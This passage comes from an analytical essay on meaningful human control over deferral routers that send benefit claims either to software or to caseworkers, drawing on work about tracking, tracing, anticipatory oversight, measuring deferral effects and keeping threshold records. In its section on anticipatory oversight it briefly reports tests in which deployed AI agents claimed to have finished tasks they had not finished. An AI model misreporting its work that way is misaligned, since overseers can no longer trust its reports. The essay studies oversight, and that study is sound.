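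A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Whether it does depends on what it would do if the facts were different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Rain had stopped play and the channel was showing last year's final, but Federer goes on to win this year's too. The viewer's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost this year.

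An AI system can also be right by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that relied on snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A router could make a similar mistake. If most hardship claims used to arrive on paper, the router might learn to defer paper forms, which would work well until the office moved hardship claims online.

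If there are children at the target, for example, tracking requires a weapon system to detect them and hold back, because the commander has a reason not to attack children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the people concerned set a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose rather than requiring perfect reliability.

They also concede a point that helps the router owner, which is that the reasons can be those of a designer, programmer, legislator or policymaker, as well as those of the person operating the system. The system must still respond to those reasons sufficiently. A benefits system could therefore meet the condition by responding to parliament's reasons for protecting disabled claimants, even if no official considers those reasons when a claim arrives.

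Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the reasons to be good ones. They say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, in order to gain an advantage, still has meaningful human control over it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that tracking must mean responding to normative reasons, which are facts that really count for or against an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are whatever moves someone to act. On this view, a manager who sets the router to keep deserving claims away from sympathetic caseworkers does not have meaningful human control, however well the router carries out the plan.

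This reading creates a problem, because a family's need for money may be a reason for anyone to help them. If so, a system that responds to that need could be responding to the reasons of the minister, the router owner or the developer, and tracking cannot show which of them is responsible.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same must be true of that person's grasp that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as a drunk driver who is in no state to make choices at the moment of a crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

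The same person must meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone involved means well.

### Would a different fact change what happens to a claim?

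Take a claim x that arrives late with a letter from a hospital explaining why, and a claim x′ that is identical except that it has no letter. Suppose the letter is a good excuse, so the office should grant x and refuse x′. The system can respond to the difference if the software rules differently on the two claims, or if the router sends claims like these to a caseworker who will read the letter. It certainly fails to respond if

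g(x) = g(x′) = 0 and f(x) = f(x′),

which means that the software decides both claims and gives both the same answer.

If the router and the software use only the numerical fields on the form, x and x′ get the same routing score and the same ruling from the software. When that score is below the threshold, the letter cannot affect the outcome.

The software must then be wrong about one of the two claims, but the office receives only one of them. If the office receives x′ and the software refuses it, the refusal is correct, and no accuracy test will show that the software would also have refused x. Tracking is therefore a stricter requirement than accuracy, and an owner who can guarantee a low average error rate may still not meet it.

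The owner can fix this failure by sending every late claim to a caseworker. Suppose 600 claims arrive late each month and 90 of them come with a letter that should change the result. The office would use 600 of its 1,000 reviews to make sure someone reads those 90 letters, leaving 400 for everything else. Rule-level control can secure a response to a claimant's own reasons this way, but only by providing case-level control.

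That control can also disappear without anyone choosing to give it up. When claims under a new regulation took up all the reviews that used to go to group D, people in that group lost the only decider who could read their letters. Nobody had changed the budget or the router, but the system no longer responded to some of the reasons it had responded to the month before.

### Does anyone understand what the router does?

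Suppose an analyst at the office knows the software gets 30% of group D's claims wrong, but thinks management is responsible for the consequences. The director accepts responsibility for every claim, but knows only that the software would get 6% of all claims wrong if it decided them all. Neither meets both parts of the tracing condition. Briefing the director about group D would probably be enough to meet it, and would take very little effort.

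The Dutch benefits office may have had a gap of this kind, since the finance ministry admitted that nobody properly examined the model's purpose and output as a whole until late 2019. But the condition is also met if someone was merely in a position to understand, which is generous to an organisation that had the information and did not look at it.

Buying a router from a supplier adds a difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. The pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, a director who buys a router without asking how it selects claims has failed in that duty. If the supplier refuses to explain, much of the responsibility shifts to them.

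*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into more practical requirements. One of its examples is close to a router. An employer uses software to score video interviews and sets a passing score, and the software automatically lists the candidates who advance. Neither the employer nor the candidates learn how the software calculated the scores.

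They argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

The employer in the example has the authority to set the passing score but little ability to judge what a given score means for a candidate. In the benefits office, an operations manager who has to fit the threshold to a fixed payroll has the ability to see the results but not the authority to hire, so it would be unfair to hold that manager responsible for the shortage of caseworkers.

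Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people's decisions and the system's actions to be linked in both directions. People setting up the system should know that they are responsible for what follows, and it should be easy to find the human decisions behind any result. They acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. For a refused claim, the office would have to be able to say who set the threshold that applied that day, and why.

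### Control exercised in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for the router owner in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They write about AI agents that plan and act over long periods, such as one that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. There would be little point in having the agent if she had to approve each action, but she would notice some harms too late if she only reviewed the overall pattern afterwards.

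They propose that she also oversee the agent in advance. She states what it is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. The conditions for handing back a decision, which they call escalation triggers, include uncertainty above a certain level, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes and a gradual drift in the agent's behaviour. A deferral threshold works much like the uncertainty trigger. On this account, a human who sets the threshold thoughtfully is already overseeing the system and has chosen the terms on which cases reach a reviewer.

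Oversight at this level can also reveal patterns that case-by-case review would miss. In one example, the agent declines some meetings on the research leader's behalf, and each refusal is reasonable. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to supervising her students and would object to this, but she would not discover it by looking at one refusal. Likewise, a router owner with the right data can tell that the software wrongly refuses 13% of group C, while a caseworker reading a single file from that group can't.

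Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp's problem about whose reasons a system tracks by arguing that the reasons that matter are those people have because of their role. Anyone may have a reason to help a student, but a research leader has a particular duty to her own students. Similarly, a benefits official has duties to claimants that a software developer or a member of the public does not.

The paper calls the responsibility that comes with this kind of oversight strict moral answerability. People who are answerable for a harm owe an explanation to those it affected. They may be able to justify the harm, or excuse it by showing that they could not reasonably have known better. They may also reply that it was outside their role or that the system did not cause it. If none of these replies is available, they can acknowledge the harm or apologise. The question of blame arises only if they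 can neither justify nor excuse the harm.

This answerability is strict because it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and that nobody has this opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that there was an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. A router owner therefore can't dismiss a wrongly refused family by saying that nobody at the office saw their claim. The owner chose the arrangement under which nobody would see it, and could have chosen a safer one.

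The supplier may also have to answer for a refusal. In Baum and colleagues' view, one party's responsibility need not reduce another's, so the owner and the supplier can both be fully answerable for it.

### How far does this argument cover a benefits office?

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who oversees one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover several people who share oversight, or an institution that acts as the overseer. A benefits office is an institution, and a finance director, a minister and an analyst may each control part of its router, so it falls outside the account on both counts.

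They also warn that oversight in advance can produce an illusion of control. An office might have a written policy, regular inspections and a record of revisions, and still change nothing about how the system treats people. They think their requirements make this easier to detect but do not prevent it.

They also don't think that current AI agents meet those requirements. The overseer must be able to express instructions as reasons that allow for exceptions, check the agent's behaviour against them, and make revisions that reliably take effect. They cite tests in which deployed agents, among other failures, reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They say that if a high-risk system can't meet the requirements, the right response is to delay deploying it.

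A deferral router is simpler than these agents and meets some of the requirements more easily. Its owner can change the threshold in minutes and check that the change took effect. But Baum and colleagues reject opaque targets as instructions, and a threshold on a learned score is close to one. An owner who wanted to rely on their argument would at least have to write down the reasons for the threshold.

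Their argument against reviewing every action also has less force here. An agent produces a stream of small actions with no obvious point to step in, whereas each benefit claim ends in one ruling that a caseworker could make. The office leaves most claims to software because it can't afford enough caseworkers. That may be a good reason, but it does not show that human control of each case is impossible.

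### Reasons that nobody foresaw

A rule made in advance can respond only to facts that its makers thought to include or that happen to affect its inputs. Suppose a computer failure at a bank leaves hundreds of claimants without the statements they need. A caseworker who reads their explanations can see that a missing statement no longer suggests hidden income. The software still counts the missing statement against them, and if the estimates behind the routing score are just as out of date, the router leaves the claims with the software.

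Baum and colleagues accept much of the philosophy behind this objection. They adopt, as a working assumption, Jonathan Dancy's view that the same fact can be a reason for doing something in one situation and against doing it in another. In their example, the research leader's agent may decline media requests from strangers, but then a request comes from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. They say no fuller version of the original permission could have dealt with this in advance. Someone could have written in that exception, but there will always be others.

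Their remedy is to escalate unfamiliar cases and to revise the instructions after inspection. Escalation helps only if the system flags an unforeseen case as unusual, and a case with a missing bank statement may not be flagged, because missing statements are common. Revising the instructions helps later claimants but comes too late for the first ones affected. Software that can read claimants' letters would do better than software that uses only numbers, although it would still have to recognise which details matter. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models did well on ready-made moral dilemmas but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from descriptions that included irrelevant details. Newer models may do better.

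A defender of the router can reply that caseworkers also miss things, and that tracking requires only a sufficient response to reasons. This reply is fair for the many claims that raise nothing new. If the software can read every fact that matters to a claim and weighs each one correctly, a caseworker would not make the decision more responsive to reasons. The objection to the router does succeed against the broader view that an owner who has set the router well controls every case it leaves to the software.

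### Does each person have a claim to individual consideration?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some opponents of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, think it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, even if the machine makes no mistakes. A similar argument applies to benefit claims, though they are rarely a matter of life and death. A rule treats a claimant as an example of a type, using categories that someone chose before she applied. She may reasonably want a person to ask whether the rule fits her case before the office acts on it. If nobody does, the office has failed to give her something she was due, even if its decision is correct.

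In their hiring example, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues identify a related interest, applicants' "autonomy over self-representation". Applicants want some control over how they present themselves, and they lose much of it when software reduces an interview to a score they never see. A claimant who writes a careful letter has the same interest in having a person read it.

Applying this argument to every claim would harm claimants. Giving group A's simple claims to caseworkers would add 180 errors a month, so anyone who thinks every claimant must have a human decision has to justify those extra errors. Most people whose claims the software grants correctly within a day would probably not want to wait for a caseworker.

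Staff time is the other constraint. If a proper review takes an hour and the office has time for 1,000, spreading the same hours over 10,000 claims gives each one six minutes, so everyone would get a human decision but few would get much consideration. The reported 20-second approvals of names on the Lavender list are an extreme example of how short reviews can become.

The argument is much stronger when it covers only people whom the office is about to refuse and who ask for a human to look at their claim. They have the most to lose, and many have something to say that the form did not cover. A router owner can set aside reviews for them. The owner's defenders could accept this version without giving up their view, because it is a rule about how to treat a class of people. But they would also be conceding that control of the rule was not enough for those claimants, since the rule helps them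 by having a person review their claims.

### Answering for a policy and deciding about a person

Being answerable for a result is different from having controlled it. An employer may have to answer for an accident caused by a careless delivery driver, even though the employer was not driving. Baum and colleagues' account makes this difference clear, because strict answerability applies even to harms that nobody could have foreseen. They describe handing continuous work to an agent as a "renunciation" of control over the particular action that causes a harm. Their theory can ensure that someone owes the family an explanation, but that obligation is not evidence that anyone controlled what happened to them.

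The router owner also can't give a claimant the same kind of explanation as a caseworker. A caseworker who refuses a claim can tell the claimant what was wrong with it and why her letter did not change the result. If the claim was left to software, nobody read her letter, so the router owner can explain why the office handled 1,200 claims like hers that way, but not why the letter failed to persuade anyone.

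Defenders of the owner can reply that this sets the standard for control too high. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the outcome, although they did not choose heads or tails. Likewise, if the office draws lots to pick which 200 of group C's tied claims get a caseworker, whoever chose the lottery must accept responsibility for its results. But it would be odd to say that this person decided which 200 claims were picked, because they left that to chance.

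Criminal law suggests a more precise way to describe what the owner controls. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) examines when programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars could be criminally responsible for the harm these cause. It argues that a programmer's control can extend to what the machine does in use, after the programming ends. But this control covers only risks that the programmer could understand and foresee, and that it was the programmer's job to prevent. If a self-driving car that is following the traffic rules kills a pedestrian who unforeseeably slips and falls in front of it, the programmer probably did not cause the death in the legal sense.

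The same distinction is useful for the benefits office, although setting a threshold is not a crime. An owner who moves group C from caseworkers to software can foresee about 96 more wrongful refusals a month, so not knowing the families' names is a poor defence. But if nobody could have predicted the refusals that followed the bank's computer failure, the owner may owe an explanation for them without having had control over them.

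Control of the router can therefore count as meaningful human control over how the office treats a kind of claim, if the system responds to the reasons that matter for that kind and someone understands its effects and accepts responsibility for them. This control extends to a particular claim only when the software can take into account the facts that matter in that claim, or when a caseworker will read it. For the claimant with the hospital letter, that depends on whether the owner thought to send late claims to a caseworker.

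## What would let router owners answer for their choices?

An owner who sends every late claim to a caseworker probably has a good reason, but still needs to find out whether doing so helps. The owner has to measure what changes when a caseworker handles the claims, and know what is lost by placing each limit on the router.

### Measuring what deferral does

Organisations usually judge a router by the accuracy of the whole system. Palomba and colleagues argue that this accuracy does not isolate the effect of deferring cases to humans, and they borrow a method from drug trials and policy evaluation. Each case has two potential results, one if the machine decides and one if a human does. The effect of deferral is the difference between them, but normally only one of the two decides, so only one result is observed.

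For deferred claims, the office can get around this by running the software on them afterwards without acting on its answers. If it also establishes the right answers, it can compare the caseworkers and the software on the same claims. In the example with 800 reviews, caseworkers make 96 errors on group D, where the software would have made 240, so deferral raises accuracy on these claims by 18 percentage points. Across all 10,000 claims, the gain is only 1.44 points. Palomba and colleagues prove that the overall gain equals the gain on deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred, here 8%. A small overall gain can therefore hide a large benefit to the people whose claims reach a caseworker.

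They tested seven routing methods on one artificial dataset and four real ones, using stored human answers. When the most accurate method for each dataset deferred 10% of cases to people, accuracy on those cases rose by 26.5 points for everyday photographs and 29.5 points for tweets that might be offensive. The gain for galaxy images was 9.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the router deferred more than 30% of the galaxy images, people did worse on the deferred images than the machine would have.

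The same method can show who benefits from deferral. When a router deferred 20% of chest X-rays, accuracy on those X-rays rose by 26.2 points for male patients. The gains for female patients were smaller and not significant at any setting. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women, which is too strong a conclusion for a test set of about 880 X-rays. Even so, an owner with such a result should not claim that human review helps everyone.

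### Comparing cases on either side of the cut-off

Sometimes the machine's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, for example because a company withholds them from an outside auditor. Even an office that has those answers lacks caseworkers' rulings on the claims its software decided, so it can't directly measure what effect more human review would have.

Palomba and colleagues' solution is to compare cases that score just above the threshold with cases that score just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. With a threshold of 0.10, a claim that scores 0.101 goes to a caseworker and one that scores 0.099 stays with the software, though the two are probably much alike. Let T be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and let K be the routing score. The effect of deferral at the threshold t is

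(average T as K approaches t from above) − (average T as K approaches t from below).

If caseworkers correctly decide 85% of the claims just above the line and the software correctly decides 76% of those just below it, the effect is about nine percentage points.

This comparison can also check the router. When every error counts as 1, a score of 0.10 means that caseworkers should be ten percentage points more accurate than the software. If accuracy hardly changes at that threshold, the router has overestimated the value of reviewing the cases that barely qualified for review.

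The method assumes continuity, meaning that neither decider's expected accuracy would change abruptly at the threshold. This fails if claimants learn how to push their scores over the threshold. It may also fail if caseworkers try harder on a claim because they know the router deferred it, as people may have done with the wildlife photographs. An auditor can look for warning signs, such as an unusual number of claims just above the threshold, a sudden change in claimants' ages there, or similar jumps at thresholds that nobody uses. Finding none of these does not prove that the assumption holds.

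Palomba and colleagues also assume that the result in one case does not depend on how the router handles the others. The experiments on tired reviewers and lopsided queues give reason to doubt this. The estimate is therefore more reliable for moving a few claims across the line than for moving a thousand.

On the artificial data, the method worked as expected. The effect at the cut-off was −35.6 points when the machine kept 20% of cases and +48.5 points when it kept 60%. It was indistinguishable from zero when the machine kept between 40% and 50%, the range where the whole system was most accurate. On the real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because the test sets were small.

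The estimate holds only near the cut-off, so the office can learn little from a result at 0.10 about claims that score 0.02 or 0.40. If two branches used the same software and similar staff but different cut-offs, the office could estimate the effect for scores between the two, with some further assumptions. It would also need finely graded scores, because with only four, as in the example of groups A to D, there may be no claims near the cut-off to compare.

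### Putting a price on each limit

An owner often has to respect several limits at once, such as a review budget and a maximum difference between two groups. Charusaie and Samadi show how to combine them in one rule. For each claim, the system can refuse, grant or defer. Each option starts with its probability of being right. The rule then subtracts a price for each limit, multiplied by how much of that limit the option uses, and picks the option with the highest total:

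probability of being right − k₁ · (use of limit 1) − k₂ · (use of limit 2) − …

In Okati and colleagues' rule, the threshold is the amount by which expected loss would fall for each unit of review budget added, when the increase is small. Loosening a limit that the system would meet anyway would not reduce the loss.

Limits on differences between groups are harder to see in the result. Suppose recent arrivals have a lower grant rate than long-term residents, and the office wants to narrow the gap. The two groups are the same size. With a weight of 0.02 on the gap, the formula subtracts 0.04 for granting a resident's claim and adds 0.04 for granting a recent arrival's. It also subtracts 0.08 for each review.

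Two claimants, one from each group, might file claims that look the same. The software gives each a 50% chance of qualifying. A caseworker would be right 60% of the time on such claims and would grant 70% of them.

| Option | Resident | Recent arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Software grants | 0.460 | 0.540 |
| Caseworker decides | 0.492 | 0.548 |

The software refuses the resident, and the recent arrival gets a caseworker. Without the limit on the gap, both would get a caseworker, because 0.60 − 0.08 is more than 0.50. The owner may think the smaller gap justifies this, but should be able to explain it to the resident. Discrimination law might also forbid the rule, because it depends on which group a claimant belongs to.

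The figure for each limit shows roughly how many errors a small change in that limit would cause or prevent. Here, narrowing the permitted gap by one percentage point would add about two errors a month, while 100 more reviews would prevent about eight.

Charusaie and Samadi point out that making the software and the caseworkers fair separately is not enough. Suppose the software grants 40% of claims from each group and caseworkers grant 60% from each. If the router defers 30% of one group and 8% of the other, their overall grant rates are 46% and 41.6%, even though the software and the caseworkers each treat the groups alike.

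Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on the Florida rearrest data, using predictions people made from written descriptions of 1,000 cases. It achieved smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, though it was not necessarily more accurate when larger gaps were acceptable. They also tested it on American income data with a simulated expert who was 85% accurate on one racial group and 60% on the other. The system stayed within its limits on new data and became more accurate as they loosened the limits. An owner could plot accuracy against the limit in this way to show how much accuracy a stricter limit would sacrifice before choosing one.

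### Routing donated kidneys

The kidney study, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (October 2026), openly states its error weight in a field where both kinds of error can hurt a patient. In the United States, organ procurement organisations offer each donated kidney to patients in a ranked order. Kidneys deteriorate during this process, and nearly 30% of those recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. An organisation can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but doing so skips patients higher on the list.

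The researchers used records of 143,821 kidneys and kept 21,574 of them for the final test. Their models estimate p, the chance that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept a kidney. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence costs 1, and taking an easy one out of sequence costs β. Comparing the expected costs, as with Meta's cut-offs, shows that a kidney should stay in sequence if

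p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

They set β at 0.5, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would leave the sequence. If the two errors counted equally, the threshold would be one-half and the same kidney would stay.

Two models built from readable rules each produced a 99% confidence interval for p, and each recommended an action only if its whole interval was on one side of the threshold. The models agreed on 17,121 kidneys, and only one made a recommendation for another 3,060. The system deferred the rest because neither model made a recommendation or the two disagreed.

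A stricter policy would act only when both models agreed, which would raise the share of kidneys sent for review from 6.5% to 20.6%. By the study's measure of loss, the extra reviews would prevent the equivalent of leaving about 167 hard-to-place kidneys in sequence, or one for every 18 reviews. An owner could use that figure to decide whether the extra reviews were worthwhile. However, the "reviewer" in these calculations was a more complex machine-learning model, so the figure does not show how well people would do.

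The researchers also had an AI agent compare 113 of the learned rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and reversing eight. One of the eight took kidneys out of sequence if they had a good overall quality score but very high creatinine, a possible sign of acute injury. Transplant centres had accepted few such kidneys early, but recent studies suggest that this injury doesn't necessarily make a transplant fail sooner, so the agent proposed keeping these kidneys in sequence. That could be medically sound and still waste kidneys if centres keep refusing them. Physicians could realistically check all 113 rules, starting with those the agent objected to.

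The system flagged 1,920 (70.1%) of the 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste. The study can't show whether faster placement would have saved them, because it excluded donors with a record of out-of-sequence offers. The system would also have taken about 2,400 kidneys out of sequence unnecessarily, bypassing patients with higher priority.

### Approving the software and reviewers together

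Organisations often test software before they use it, but the results people get also depend on the threshold and the reviewers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing all three as one system. Their method, developed at the company Scale AI, calculates the system's reliability as

R = c · a + (1 − c) · a_h,

where c is coverage, a is the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and a_h is the share of deferred cases that human review gets right.

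The organisation sets a reliability target and uses one set of cases to find the cheapest threshold that meets it. It then freezes the threshold and tests it on new cases. The system passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its reliability is at or above the target. If it fails, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers below a confidence threshold counted as going to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted whether it was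 right. Estimated reliability with review was also higher for Sonnet 5, at 85.6%, than for GPT-5.4, at 82.8%.

Another system, GLM-5.2, needed review on 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%. It failed because the lower end of its interval, 72.5%, was below the required level. An organisation that looked only at the estimate would have approved it.

The weak point is that no clinician reviewed the deferred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time, whichever cases the threshold sent to reviewers. Real reviewers might do worse, since deferred cases are often harder, so the paper also reports the lowest rate of successful review at which each system would still pass, 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could check whether its own clinicians do better than these rates.

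The benefits office could do the same. Suppose it must decide at least 95% of claims correctly, which allows 500 errors a month. When caseworkers review 800 claims, the software makes 360 errors on the rest, so caseworkers can make at most 140, an error rate of 17.5%. Their actual rate of 12% is below that limit, though the office would have to allow for uncertainty in both figures. If their rate rose above 17.5%, the system would miss its target even if the software had not changed.

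### What should a threshold record contain?

Chatrath and colleagues recommend a versioned record of the software, the kinds of cases, the scoring method and the evidence behind each approval. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a similar log for software that writes medication instructions in plain language. The log records which warning sent a text to human review, which passage triggered the warning and what kind of reviewer must resolve it. Supervisors look for trends, such as repeated corrections of the same kind, and use them to adjust the thresholds.

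Neither proposal covers which people a different threshold would affect. A record for the benefits office, which has 800 reviews and a threshold of 0.10, could include that information.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who set it | The director, with authority from the minister, on an analyst's proposal. Finance set the budget of 800 reviews. |
| What it covers | New claims from January to June, with the current version of the software |
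| Error weights | Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants count equally. If a refusal counted more than about 2.6 times as much, group C would come before group D. |
| Next step down | Caseworkers also decide group C's 1,200 claims: 96 fewer wrongful refusals, 12 more wrongful grants |
| Next step up | Software also decides group D's 800 claims: 8 more wrongful refusals, 136 more wrongful grants |
| Assumption about reviewers | Caseworkers get 12% of deferred claims wrong. The most the target allows is 17.5%. |
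| Triggers for revision | New software, a new regulation, caseworker errors above 17.5%, or a marked change in who gets deferred. Otherwise, the end of June. |

The two "next step" entries show that the office uses its reviews mainly to prevent wrongful grants, and that another 1,200 reviews a month would prevent the wrongful refusal of 96 eligible households. The director may have a good reason for not paying for those reviews, but the record makes it hard for the director to avoid stating that reason.

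The triggers matter because a threshold can become outdated without anyone changing it. In the kidney study, the share of kidneys accepted early fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. If the office sets its threshold by percentile, the record should describe that procedure and require a new decision when the resulting threshold changes substantially. According to Chatrath and colleagues, some changes, such as a different reliability target, need only a new calculation, while changes to the software or the kinds of cases need a new test.

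Such records can become a formality. An office could copy last year's entries, get the director's signature and keep whatever threshold its staffing budget allows. This would create the illusion of control that Baum and colleagues warn about. Jerry and colleagues observe that human oversight in many AI systems is already only a single review step or a nominal approval screen. They have not tested their own design with users, and none of the work cited here tested whether keeping records improves owners' decisions.

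The objection is strongest against records that only describe a decision. The table also makes predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. If caseworkers decided a random sample of group C's claims each month, the office could check whether the software wrongly refuses 13% of that group, as the table predicts. An expiry date would at least force someone to renew the threshold, though a busy director might renew it without reading the figures. It would probably help more if someone outside the office could see the record and reopen the decision. The two senators who asked Meta for a list of its threshold changes could neither see the record nor reopen the decisions.
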